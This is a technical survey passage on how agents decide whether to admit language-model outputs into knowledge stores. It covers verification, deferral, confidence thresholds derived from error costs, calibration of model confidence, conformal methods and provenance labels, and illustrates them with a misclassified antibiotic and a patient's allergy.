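Agreeing sources, like repeated records in a store, count as separate evidence only if their errors are independent. Suppose two drug references each list the wrong class for 10 percent of drugs, and each wrong answer is equally likely to be any of ten other classes. If the errors are independent, the references agree on a wrong class for only 0.1 percent of drugs (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If one reference copied the other, they agree on a wrong class for 10 percent, and the second adds no evidence. Two Wikipedia pages in different languages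 may fall anywhere between these cases, because editors often translate one from the other.

Checking the entry for amoxicillin against two independent references would reveal the wrong drug class, since both would list the drug as a penicillin. Querying the same model repeatedly is a much weaker test. It would have caught DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Kalai, but a model that has learned the wrong class for a drug may repeat the error every time.

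### Soar agents that test model answers

An agent with a body can check a language model's answer against its surroundings. In *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis*, Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2024) added STARS, an early example of this approach, to a simulated robot controlled by Soar. The robot had to learn where things belong in a kitchen or an office. For each object, it retrieved several candidate goals from GPT-3, such as "the mug is in the cupboard and the cupboard is closed".

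The agent then simulated acting on each answer to test whether it could parse the sentence, whether everything mentioned was visible in the room, and whether it could perform the implied actions. If an answer involved moving a dish rack the robot could not grab, for example, the agent sent the model a correction ("No. Rack is not grabbable.") and collected new answers. GPT-4 chose among the answers that passed.

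Most of the model's answers failed these tests. The robot could not have used 58 percent of the answers for groceries, over 70 percent for the kitchen and 85 percent for the office.

| Task | Completed without STARS | Completed with STARS |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy the kitchen | 52.5% | 77.5% |
| Store groceries | 66.7% | 94.4% |
| Organize the office | 35.7% | 92.9% |

Such tests can still admit goals that are wrong for a particular setting. In the kitchen, every goal the robot used was at least reasonable, but the robot could not tell a clean mug from a dirty one, so it put some dishes in sensible places that were wrong for that kitchen. When the researchers told GPT-4 to assume that dishes on the table were dirty, completion rose to 92.5 percent. Checks against the robot's own perception could not have supplied that fact.

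When the agent asked the user to confirm each goal with a yes or no, it completed every task. For the kitchen, the user needed 127 words in total, compared with 403 when the agent presented untested answers. The admission checks let the user focus on questions that only a human could settle. The agent permanently learned each confirmed goal and later repeated the tasks without the language model.

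Lindes and Skiker (2025), in *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World*, propose the same arrangement for a kitchen assistant built on Soar. The agent would compare a model's answer with what it has learned about the kitchen, and could ask its user to confirm a new fact before acting on it. They have not tested this part of the design in a working agent.

For the entry "amoxicillin is a macrolide", the most reliable check in the sequence is to ask a pharmacist, who would reject it. This is also the slowest check, and people who have to confirm hundreds of entries a day may start approving them without reading. Rules are harder to confirm by asking a person, although an agent can test some of them by acting.

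### Only tool-attested values as premises

The strictest policy admits none of the model's statements as evidence. The model may choose which tools to call and propose a line of reasoning, but every fact in that reasoning must come from a tool. Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, implements this policy in EG-VAR, a system that answers questions about tables.

It works in four steps:

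1. A language model translates the question into a formal goal in Lean 4, the proof checker.
2. The model requests values or calculations from the table. Ordinary software carries out each request and attaches a record of it, called an attestation, which the model cannot produce itself.
3. A rule called a lift turns the attested result into a statement about the world. For example, it may turn "this cell contains 'penicillins'" into "amoxicillin is a penicillin". The lifts for each table go through an audit in advance.
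4. The model proposes an answer with a proof. If Lean accepts the proof, the system labels the answer as verified, and if no proof succeeds, it abstains.

A model that misclassifies amoxicillin as a macrolide cannot get that claim verified from a correct drug table, because no tool call will return the value needed to support it. Ren proves that every verified answer rests on attested tool results, the audited lifts and a fixed set of axioms, and that Lean has checked every step from these to the answer.

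EG-VAR answered all 120 test questions correctly when given correct formal goals in advance. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model EG-VAR used, answered 114 correctly with the same tools but no proofs. Ren also altered tables to contradict common knowledge, for example by giving Italy a GDP of $50. With tools alone, Sonnet followed the altered table in 16 of 20 cases with extreme changes and 18 of 20 with subtle ones. In the other cases it gave the real-world answer. EG-VAR followed the table every time. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also scored 20 out of 20 on both sets with tools alone, so the advantage of proofs varies between models.

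The proof does not establish whether the question was translated correctly or whether the lifts are true. When the models had to write the formal goals themselves, Sonnet mistranslated 4 of the 120 questions and Opus mistranslated 2. Suppose Ana's notes record a rash from penicillin, but her allergy list is empty. A doctor asks whether she has ever reacted to penicillin, and the model translates this as "Is penicillin on Ana's allergy list?" The tool attests that the list is empty, and Lean accepts a proof that the answer is no, because the formal question does not cover the notes.

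A wrong lift can do more damage because the system reuses it. Suppose a drug table has a column of alternatives for allergic patients, and a lift treats that column as the drug's class. The cell for amoxicillin correctly contains "macrolides", so the system can prove that amoxicillin is a macrolide, and it will make the same kind of mistake for every other drug in the table. Ren's guarantee still holds because the conclusion rests on an attested value. Ren lists wrong lifts, unfaithful translations and some kinds of corruption in the source data as outside the guarantee.

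### True entries that fail the checks

Each additional check can also reject more true entries. If six checks each pass 97 percent of true entries and their errors are independent, 83 percent of true entries pass all six (0.97⁶).

Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, found a less obvious drawback. They had a language model decide whether to admit memories that conversations fully supported. They then repeated the test with the same memories and evidence, but also asked the model to confirm two or four additional statements, all true and supported by the same conversation.

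| Model used as verifier | No extra statements | Two extra | Four extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 99.4% admitted | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97.4% | not tested | 35.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 93.3% | 12.1% | 2.6% |

With four extra statements, Gemma rejected nearly every valid memory although it had found no defect. Qwen's decisions hardly changed, but its support scores fell for 98.7 percent of the memories, so a stricter cutoff would have rejected more of them. Designers often make verification more thorough by breaking an entry into many small claims and checking each one. These results suggest that they should measure how many valid entries this method rejects before relying on it.

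Checking against too little text also leads to wrong rejections. In a sample of 400 real memories from two datasets, the passages the memory system cited were insufficient to support 42.5 percent of the memories from one dataset and 51 percent from the other. In about 60 percent of these cases, other passages from earlier in the conversation supplied the missing support. Gemma kept 58 percent of the memories that the wider search had shown to be valid when given only the cited passages, and 95.5 percent when also given the additional passages.

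However, the additional passages also led Gemma to admit more unsupported memories, 76.9 percent instead of 66.7 percent. Across the three methods of checking, the three models admitted between 59 and 90 percent of unsupported memories. Many of these combined true details into a false statement. In one conversation, Sharon Brown hoped to set up a sports academy and had supportive friends, but the memory stated that she was actively building the academy with their support. A verifier that looks for each detail separately will find something to match it.

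The verifiers were moderately sized open-weight models, and the strongest models of late 2026 may be considerably better. Language models also produced most of the labels for what counts as supported, although human reviewers agreed with 96 percent of a sample.

Wrongly rejecting an entry can do as much harm as wrongly admitting one. Liu and Zhao gave models a correct memory, a distorted one or none, and asked questions that depended on it. Distorting the memory raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, and removing it raised the rate by 93 to 99.5 points. If an overcautious check rejects a correct entry for Ana's penicillin allergy, she is as unprotected as if the model had missed the allergy.

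### Deferral

An agent can hold an entry outside the store until more evidence arrives, rather than admitting or rejecting it immediately. This is especially useful for statements that may become true. If a user says "I've been thinking about maybe moving to Seattle", a memory system may store Seattle as the user's home. Rejecting the statement avoids that error but loses the fact that the user is considering a move.

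In *AgentMemGate*, Sharma, Fowlersmith and Maamari (2026) built a gate that keeps speculation out of a user's profile until a later message confirms it. After a language model extracts a possible fact and matches it to a profile field, such as home city, a classifier labels it as speculation, a completed event, a correction or something else. The gate writes everything except speculation to the profile. For each speculation, a model describes what would confirm the plan and what would show that the user had dropped it, and the gate compares every later message with both descriptions. It moves the value into the profile if a message confirms the plan and deletes it if a message shows that the user has dropped the plan. Until then, the assistant cannot use the value.

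The researchers tested the gate on invented conversations in which plans came true, fell through or stayed open. They used two extractors, both running on GPT-5.5. The literal one would record Seattle as the user's home city, while the cautious one would record that the user is considering Seattle.

| Measure | Literal, no gate | Literal, gate | Cautious, no gate | Cautious, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
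| Main set: unfulfilled plans stored as fact while still open | 87.5% | 0% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Main set: final questions answered correctly | 65% | 95% | 88.3% | 90% |
| Harder set: unfulfilled plans stored as fact at the end | 23.9% | 3.4% | 10.2% | 5.7% |
| Harder set: final questions answered correctly | 53.7% | 66.7% | 53.1% | 62.6% |

The gate helped the literal extractor most. The cautious extractor already avoided most errors on the main set, but in a separate test it stored more plans as facts when users sounded more certain. The gated versions stored none in that test. The main set had only 40 unfulfilled plans, so observing zero errors there is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9 percent.

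A memory system can score well on final questions despite earlier errors. On the harder set, the commercial system Mem0 answered 78.9 percent of final questions correctly, but it presented 35.2 percent of pending plans as current fact before the outcome was known. An assistant that relies on such an error to book a restaurant can book it in the wrong city, even if the user's next message corrects the record.

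Deferral can fail when users confirm a plan only indirectly, by mentioning in passing something they now do. In such cases, the gated literal system answered 13 of 20 questions correctly and the ungated one answered 19. The ungated system scored higher because it had stored the plans too early, in conversations where the plans happened to come true. The larger problem was that many plans never reached the gate. On the harder set, the gate held only 55 percent of plans from the literal extractor and 33 percent from the cautious one. For example, the cautious extractor recorded a user's interest in a messenger bag under a label that matched no field in the profile, so the system neither stored the plan nor held it.

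An agent that defers entries should record why it deferred each one. FrameX distinguishes a failed model call, a reply in the wrong format, an unclear judgment and a question that the available facts do not settle. The agent can repeat a failed call, but an unsettled question needs new evidence.

With a closed-world reasoner, deferral is not automatically cautious. If the agent holds back `allergic(ana, penicillins)` because the chart mentions only a childhood rash, Ana can get the drug in the meantime. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) describes a policy that takes account of this difference when selecting stored memories for an assistant's answer. If a memory's status is uncertain, the policy excludes unverified facts but keeps constraints and preferences. An allergy works as a constraint, so the agent should respect it even while it is in doubt. A designer can write this into the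 rule:

```
may_give(P,D) :- prescribed(P,D), in_class(D,C),
                 not allergic(P,C), not pending_allergy(P,C).
```

Ana now gets no amoxicillin while it is unknown whether she is allergic, provided the store lists the drug under the right class. Somebody still has to arrange the allergy test, or the rule will withhold penicillins from her indefinitely because of a rash that may have had another cause.

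## Confidence thresholds for admission

An agent should admit, reject or defer an entry depending on how likely the entry is to be true. Many agents give each candidate a confidence score and admit those that score above a threshold. The right threshold depends on how harmful it is to admit a false entry compared with rejecting a true one.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

Suppose a candidate entry is true with probability *p*, admitting a falsehood costs *F*, and omitting a truth costs *O*. Admitting the entry has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and leaving it out has an expected cost of *pO*. Admission is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*F* < *pO*, which rearranges to

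*p* > *F* / (*F* + *O*)

If a false drug class is 19 times as harmful as a missing one, the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95. If both mistakes are equally harmful, it is 0.5.

For Ana's penicillin allergy, by contrast, omitting a true fact is worse than admitting a false one. A false allergy means she gets a second-choice antibiotic, while a missing one could lead to a dangerous reaction. If the omission is 19 times as harmful, the agent should admit any allergy with a probability above 0.05, and a childhood rash might well be enough evidence for that. A single threshold for the whole store would be badly wrong for either drug classes or allergies. Under the closed-world assumption, *O* must also include the harm from anything the reasoner concludes from the fact's absence.

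Kalai and colleagues propose the same rule for testing language models. The prompt includes an instruction to answer only if the model is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, which is 19 points at *t* = 0.95. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a way to train models to follow such targets, after an earlier method failed to produce different behavior for different targets. An agent using a model trained this way could put its threshold in the prompt.

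The agent can often check an entry before deciding whether to admit it. If a perfectly reliable check carries a loss of *C*, checking has the lowest expected loss when *p* lies between *C*/*O* and 1 − *C*/*F*. With *O* = 1, *F* = 19 and *C* = 0.5, the agent should omit entries with *p* below 0.5, check those between 0.5 and about 0.97, and admit the rest. An entry at 0.96 passes the simple threshold, but the agent should still check it, because admitting it has an expected loss of 0.76, compared with 0.5 for checking.

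Published systems tend to set their thresholds at round numbers. The memory system of Zhao and colleagues prompts the user for clarification when a value scores below 0.6, which would be the right threshold if a falsehood were 1.5 times as harmful as an omission. Zhang and Li recommend 0.7, which implies a ratio of about 2.3. They chose it by trying several thresholds on synthetic cases rather than by estimating the harm of each kind of error.

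### Calibration

The formula requires calibrated confidence scores, meaning that about 80 percent of the entries that get 0.8 are true, and likewise for every other value. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, which sorts entries into groups by confidence and averages the gap between each group's mean confidence and its share of true entries. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Lower values are better for both measures.

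Besides being calibrated, a confidence score must discriminate, which means giving higher values to true entries than to false ones. About 75 percent of the triples in GPTKB v1.5 were true, so a score of 0.75 for every triple would be perfectly calibrated, but any threshold would admit all of them or none. Researchers measure discrimination with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true entry outscores a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

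ConsistencyGate shows that a confidence threshold can't be read as the minimum probability that an admitted fact is true. With Llama 4 Scout as the judge on synthetic cases, about 14 percent of admitted facts were false at thresholds of both 0.3 and 0.5, compared with 0.3 percent at 0.7 and 0.1 percent at 0.9. Moving the threshold within most of the scale made little difference because few scores fell there. In tests on real conversations, over a third of the facts admitted at 0.7 were false, whereas a calibrated score would have kept that share below 30 percent. The share should be lower with an ordinary extractor, which proposes fewer false facts.

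### Where the probability comes from

Agents usually get *p* from token probabilities, from agreement between repeated samples, or by prompting the model for an estimate. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so software can average the probabilities of the tokens in "macrolide". This takes almost no extra computation, but it measures how likely the model was to write those words, which is only indirectly related to whether they are true. To measure agreement, the agent asks the same question several times with some randomness and counts how often the answers match.

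The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one as an extra field in its output. *NeuSymMS* (2026) describes a neurosymbolic memory in which a small language model extracts facts such as "the user lives in Toronto" and attaches its own confidence to each, 0.95 in this example. *GAAMA* (2026) reports that in a memory graph built from long conversations, most facts had a confidence of exactly 0.95 and none had less than 0.80. The system's threshold of 0.6 for storing its own later answers would have admitted all of these facts.

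Some systems adjust the model's confidence score. *From Extraction to Governed Memory* (2026) gives a formula that multiplies the score by the strength of the evidence and by 1.0, 0.85 or 0.7, depending on whether the source states the fact explicitly, implies it or only allows an inference. The system can then add 0.15 if earlier entries support the fact or subtract 0.3 if they contradict it. An explicit fact with a confidence of 0.95, full evidence strength and earlier support scores 1.10, so the result is a ranking score and not a probability. The bonus for earlier support also raises the score of a false entry that repeats an older one.

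### How well current models are calibrated

The confidence that small models state is nearly useless for judging whether their answers are right. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Their token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones substantially better.

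The largest models differ in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), the stated confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 98 percent for almost all its answers, but it was right about 82 percent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried. Each condition had only about 120 scored answers per model, but GPT-5.6 Sol's 16-point gap is too large to be due to chance.

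When stated confidence exceeds accuracy, using a threshold can do more harm than rejecting every entry. Suppose an agent with a threshold of 0.95 admits 100 entries, each with a stated confidence of 0.98, and 18 are false. If rejecting a true entry does 1 unit of harm and admitting a false one does 19, admitting all 100 does 342 units of harm, whereas rejecting them all would have done 82.

ffrench-Constant (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103. Guessing at random and honestly stating a 25 percent chance of being right would score 0.1875. Several models did worse than that despite reasonable accuracy, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, so a developer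 can't choose a model for this purpose by its accuracy.

Combining confidence signals helps. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) presents PCC, a method that uses two signals. The first is the gap between the probabilities of the tokens for "true" and "false". For the second, the model explains a claim once assuming it is true and once assuming it is false, and another model measures how far the explanations contradict each other. If the model knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia, both explanations should mention it. PCC looks up any claim on which either signal is low. On one set of scientific claims, the combined signal reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's calibration error from 23.5 points with stated confidence to 12.9. That is still too large for a threshold of 0.95, where the whole margin is five points.

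### Why repeated answers can agree on a falsehood

Repeated samples share the model's learned errors. If a model has learned to answer "macrolide" with 98 percent probability, eight samples will all give that answer 85 percent of the time (0.98⁸). Agreement measures how concentrated the model's answers are. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh and Shokri, 2026) similarly concludes that hallucination detection methods measure consistency instead of correctness.

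In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model repeated in all 15 random samples and in its single most likely answer. They tested semantic entropy, which groups the samples by meaning and measures how widely they spread. Across four models and two sets of questions, it had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 when the wrong answers varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 when the model kept repeating the same one. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones. As models improve, checking whether samples agree may therefore miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

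A second model offers better evidence. When Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave a wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6 percent of cases. Using both models' internal states, rather than just the first's, improved detection of repeated errors in every test.

Reasoning before answering makes a model's wrong answers more likely to match. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off and compared pairs of wrong answers to the same question. With reasoning on, the chance that two wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model matched rose from 38 to 51 percent on a set of mathematics problems. Matches became more likely in all ten comparisons. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, and the two effects roughly canceled out in the accuracy of majority voting.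 The increase in matching errors matters more for an admission threshold, because strong agreement counts as a reason to commit the entry.

### Cochinescu's test of two confidence signals

In *Truth for Believable AI*, Cochinescu (2026) compared token probability and sample agreement as confidence signals in a working agent. The agent used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and its world had 60 facts about national capitals, from which the agent could also infer continents. The token signal was the average probability of the answer's tokens. The agreement signal was the share of eight random samples that matched the model's most likely answer. By default, the agent used the lower of the two signals.

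This table decided what the agent could do with a claim, given its confidence and source:

| Source of the claim | Below 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.75 | 0.75 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's memory | decline | low hedge | assert |
| A retrieved document | low hedge | high hedge | assert |
| An inference | decline | low hedge | high hedge |
| The user | low hedge | high hedge | high hedge |
| Control that ignores the source | low hedge | high hedge | assert |

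For scoring, a low hedge counted as 30 percent confidence, a high hedge as 60 and an assertion as 90. The table controls only what the agent expresses, but an admission policy could use the same design to control what it stores.

Cochinescu set seven requirements before running 120 simulated conversations, in which half of the users' statements and corrections were false. Four of the requirements failed:

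| Requirement | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed confidence fits accuracy better than in two controls, using token probability | 0.02 | failed |
| The same, using agreement | 0.02 | failed |
| Having a store reduces self-contradiction | 0.03 | failed (0.029) |
| Using source types reduces confident falsehoods | 0.02 | failed (0.012) |
| Every acknowledged error matches a logged change | 100% | passed (42 of 42) |
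| The agent accepts fewer false corrections than true ones | 10 points | passed (42.0% against 87.5%) |
| Accuracy when answering stays about the same | within 0.05 | passed |

The first two failures were partly due to how calibration was measured. A control that asserted everything looked almost perfectly calibrated because its accuracy, about 90 percent, happened to match the confidence value assigned to assertions. The table's high hedges were 96.8 percent accurate but were counted as 60 percent confidence, mainly because the agent can never assert an inference under the table's rules.

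Cochinescu then measured discrimination, which this coincidence couldn't distort. With agreement as the only signal, the AUC was 0.66. With token probability alone it was 0.41, below chance, so the agent tended to express more confidence in its wrong claims than in its right ones. For example, the model had given one outdated capital an average token probability of 0.94. With the control that ignored sources, token probability had an AUC of 0.57, so it was not misleading by itself. The problem was probably the combination of token probability and the table, because high token probabilities turned fluent errors into assertions while the table kept accurate inferences hedged.

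The evidence is limited because the model has only half a billion parameters and got 45 of the 60 capitals right. All 120 conversations also reuse the same 60 facts, so they provide less evidence than 120 independent conversations would. When Cochinescu accounted for this reuse, the 95 percent interval was 0.30 to 0.57 for token probability and 0.45 to 0.89 for agreement, and both intervals include chance. Althoubi found a similar reversal in the larger Qwen3-8B, where higher token probability predicted correct answers with reasoning off and wrong answers with reasoning on. Developers should therefore test a confidence signal on the exact system that will use it.

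The table reduced confident falsehoods to 1.8 percent, from 8.7 percent for the agent that asserted everything, but the share of questions answered also fell, from 92.5 to 83.3 percent. The worst gap was in admission, where the agent applied no threshold to corrections about facts it did not yet hold and so accepted all 62 of the false ones. Where it already held a belief, it accepted 19 of 131 false corrections and 12 of 27 true ones.

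### Thresholds from labelled examples

Conformal methods do not need a calibrated score. They use labelled examples to find a threshold that keeps the error rate below a chosen limit. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, apply the procedure to answers that a model writes from reference texts. For an agent that reads patient charts, it would work like this:

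1. A model extracts candidate entries from 99 charts, and a scoring function rates each one.
2. People label every entry as true or false.
3. For each chart, a program finds the lowest threshold that would keep out all of its false entries.
4. The program sorts these 99 thresholds and, for an error limit of 5 percent, takes the 95th from the bottom.

With *n* charts and an error limit of α, the chosen threshold is at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when the charts' lowest safe thresholds are ranked from lowest to highest. For 99 charts and a limit of 5 percent, that is the 95th. A new chart has its own lowest safe threshold, which is unknown. If the chart is like the others, its threshold is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100. There is therefore at least a 95 percent chance that it is no higher than the chosen threshold, in which case every entry the agent admits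 from that chart is true.

The assumption that the new chart is like the others is called exchangeability. Formally, the probability of the data must not depend on the order of the 100 charts. The guarantee is an average over charts. About 50 of 1,000 new charts could still contribute at least one false entry.

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when exchangeability fails. They set thresholds using claims written by GPT-4 and applied those thresholds to text by other models. Accuracy often fell below the target, with the largest drop on mathematics. They also replaced 10, 25 or 50 percent of the true claims with plausible false ones, and accuracy fell sharply. Adding enough false claims to the labelled examples restored accuracy, but the threshold then became so strict that many answers lost all their claims. An agent could break exchangeability by switching to a newer extraction model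 or reading charts from another hospital.

Even without such changes, high accuracy targets often left no claims in the answer. An empty answer counts as accurate because it contains no false claims. However, a closed-world reasoner infers from an empty allergy list that Ana has no allergies, and may then permit something she is allergic to. The method can therefore meet its target and still endanger her.

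The choice of scoring function also matters, and a bigger model is not always better. A small model trained to judge whether one text supports another matched or beat language models at scoring biographical claims, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

### Falsehoods with the confidence of facts

For some facts, a model's own confidence scores may never completely separate true statements from false ones. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) considers facts that follow no pattern, such as phone numbers, which a model can only memorize. The true statements are a tiny part of a huge set of plausible ones, and the model has limited memory. It gives each statement a confidence score, and the penalty for a mistake grows steeply with how confident the model was.

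The most memory-efficient model provably gives every fact the same high confidence. It gives most false statements a confidence of zero, but gives a fraction *q* of them the same confidence as the facts. This takes log₂(1/*q*) bits of memory per fact. With 10 bits per fact, about one false statement in a thousand is indistinguishable from a true one. A person has one true birthday and 365 false ones, so a model that scored every possible date would accept a false birthday for roughly one person in three.

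No threshold can remove these falsehoods without removing the facts as well. Guo and Li show that any yes-or-no rule based on the model's memory faces a trade-off between false admissions and omissions, however it produces its score. Their result goes further than the earlier theory of Kalai and colleagues about facts that appeared only once in training. It holds even when the model has seen every fact, the training data contain no errors, and the model may decline to answer.

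The proof describes an ideal model with a very large set of possible statements, but experiments showed a similar pattern. Guo and Li trained small networks on 15,145 random strings of letters, and the networks gave some strings outside the set the same high confidence as those inside it. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-2B on 10,000 book numbers also gave results close to the predicted limit. The theorem applies to facts recalled from memory, not to those a model can infer from a pattern, so an agent can avoid the limit by consulting a document or database. It also does not establish how many errors a large commercial model must make.

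### The lottery and the preface

Even when probabilities are perfectly calibrated, a confidence threshold can admit statements that together imply something false. Henry Kyburg described this problem in 1961 as a paradox about lotteries. Suppose a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one will win. Each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, so someone who accepts every statement with a probability above 0.95 will accept, for each ticket, that it will lose. Together these statements imply that no ticket will win, which is false. Raising the threshold does not help, because the same problem arises at any threshold below 1 if the lottery is large enough.

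A pharmacy agent could face this problem if a manufacturer reports that one vial in a batch of 100 is contaminated. Each vial has a 99 percent chance of being safe, so if that meets the admission threshold, the agent commits `safe(vial_1)` through `safe(vial_100)`. If the knowledge base also records that one vial is contaminated, it contains a contradiction. Without that record, the reasoner permits all 100 vials, including the contaminated one.

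David Makinson's 1965 paradox of the preface is closer to the ordinary case. An author has good reason to believe each statement in a book, but admits in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes. Similarly, an agent may hold 100 independent entries that are each 95 percent likely to be true. About five are probably false, and the chance that all are true is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. A classical reasoner may still combine all 100 in one argument and treat the conclusion as certain. Unlike the lottery, this need not produce a contradiction, because few knowledge bases contain an entry saying that some of the others are false.

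For a 95 percent chance that all 100 entries are true, each would need a probability of about 0.9995. Under the cost formula, that threshold makes sense only if a false entry is nearly 2,000 times as harmful as an omitted true one.

Kyburg's own solution was to restrict conjunction, so that one may accept A and accept B without accepting "A and B". An agent could approximate this with the Suppes–Adams bound, by adding up the uncertainties of the entries behind a conclusion and rejecting the conclusion if the total exceeds a limit. With a limit of 0.10, an argument could use two entries at 0.95 confidence but not three. The agent has to count the original entries, because otherwise a chain of short arguments would get around the limit. Standard logic engines combine premises freely, so the designer would have to change the reasoner.

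Another approach is to keep the probabilities and never turn them into plain facts. The agent then applies a threshold only to the final conclusion, as it could with DeepProbLog or Scallop. Zhao and colleagues' system does something similar for individual values, keeping a probability for each possible state and updating it by Bayes' rule. If a user's home is Seattle with probability 0.7 and Chicago with probability 0.3, and the user's next message is three times as likely if they live in Chicago as if they live in Seattle, Chicago's probability rises to 0.56. Keeping the probabilities loses less information, but exact calculation can become infeasible in a large store, and the answers are wrong if the system treats related errors as independent.

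Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory, developed in the 2010s, keeps ordinary logic but sets a stricter condition for belief. A belief's probability must stay above one half whenever one learns something compatible with that belief. "Ticket 1 will lose" fails this test because its probability drops to exactly one half if one learns that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2. Beliefs that pass are consistent, and one may combine them freely.

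The theory is very strict for a large store. If an agent considers 100 independent entries together, each with a probability of 0.95, it is not allowed to believe any of them individually. The first entry, for example, becomes very improbable if the agent learns that either this entry is false or all the others are. If only 13 such entries matter to a question, the agent may believe them all, because the chance that all 13 are true is 0.51, but it is not allowed to if there are 14. What the agent may believe depends on which possibilities it considers at the same time. Critics object to this dependence, but it could suit an agent that reasons about one decision at a time.

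### Thresholds that depend on the action

When an agent commits an entry, it usually doesn't know what it will use the entry for, so it can't know *F*. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead has the agent decide whether to rely on an entry just before acting on it. In the paper's example, an agent stored a shipping address 60 days ago with a confidence of 0.72. The agent can reasonably use the address to send some printed documents, but should confirm it before shipping something valuable.

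The AMV-Guard system finds the stored claims that a proposed action depends on and estimates the probability that each is wrong. It then proceeds, runs a check or declines to act. A check is useful only if its result could change the decision. Raw confidence scores were poorly calibrated in tests, so AMV-Guard combines them with features such as a claim's age and source and fits the result to labelled examples. This reduced the calibration error from 0.32 to 0.08.

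The agent's decision depends on how large a loss a mistake would cause. Suppose a claim has a 10 percent chance of being false, declining carries a loss of 1 unit, and a check carries a loss of 0.1 units and is right 90 percent of the time. By the formulas in the paper, the agent should proceed if the loss from acting on a false claim is less than about 3 units, check if it is between 3 and 72, and decline without checking if it is higher, because the check isn't reliable enough to be worth using.

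Wang and colleagues tested AMV-Guard in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment with tools for tasks such as sending messages. They deliberately made many of the stored claims outdated.

| Policy | Harmful actions | Cases in which the agent acted | Average cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 66.7% | 100% | 0 |
| Check everything | 23.7% | 62.7% | 1.98 |
| AMV-Guard, static version | 0% | 38.8% | 1.84 |
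| AMV-Guard | 0% | 44.2% | 1.22 |

None of these policies blocked a safe action. Checking everything still allowed harm, probably because some checks were noisy and some claims had no check. The zeros cover only errors the gate could have caught. When the researchers included mistakes in the agent's plans, 7 percent of runs with AMV-Guard ended in harm.

In a separate test, only the size of the loss varied, while the action and the stored claims stayed the same. AMV-Guard checked none of the low-loss cases, 16 percent of the medium-loss cases and 63 percent of the high-loss cases. It took no harmful actions in the high-loss cases, whereas a version that ignored the loss took harmful actions in 64 percent of them.

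Results were weaker in a second environment, AppWorld, where the researchers used only the decision rule, without the part that finds the relevant claims. Harmful actions fell from 19 percent with no checks to 8 percent, but the agent completed only 28 percent of its tasks, compared with 35.5 percent when it always proceeded. These estimates are rough because they come from 100 tasks, each run with both current and outdated memories.

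AMV-Guard can assess only the claims it connects to an action. With unfamiliar tools, unfamiliar data formats or loosely worded requests, it found 92 to 96 percent of the critical claims, and 8 to 15 percent of cases ended in a harmful action. These claims are even harder to find when an action depends on a derived conclusion. Before giving Ana amoxicillin, the agent would have to trace `may_give(ana, amoxicillin)` back to the drug's class and find out that a language model supplied that class.

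## Provenance labels on entries and conclusions

A provenance label records where an entry came from. The agent needs this record for each entry to trace `may_give(ana, amoxicillin)` back to a language model. The label also lets a rule or a person treat a drug class from a model's memory differently from one in a pharmacopoeia.

### What a label contains

*PAGR* (Wang and Wu, 2026) describes a framework for supplying language models with facts from a store. It labels a fact from a document with the source, the location of the passage, a hash of the passage, the extracted text, the time, and the validator that approved the fact. The hash is a short code computed from the passage, so it no longer matches if someone later edits the passage.

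Entries that come from a model need a few more fields. The label should give the type of source (such as a model's memory, a document, a user or a tool), the model and its version, and the checks that the entry passed. For amoxicillin's false class, it might look like this:

```
entry:          in_class(amoxicillin, macrolides)
source type:    model memory
source text:    none
model:          name and version
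time:           2026-12-01 09:14 UTC
checks passed:  syntax, types, consistency
```

The line "source text: none" shows that nobody has compared the entry with a drug reference, even though the checks look reassuring. If a developer finds that one version of a model often gets drug classes wrong, they can also search the labels for that version to find every entry that needs another look. Cochinescu's table, which combined a claim's source with its confidence, also depends on a reliable source type.

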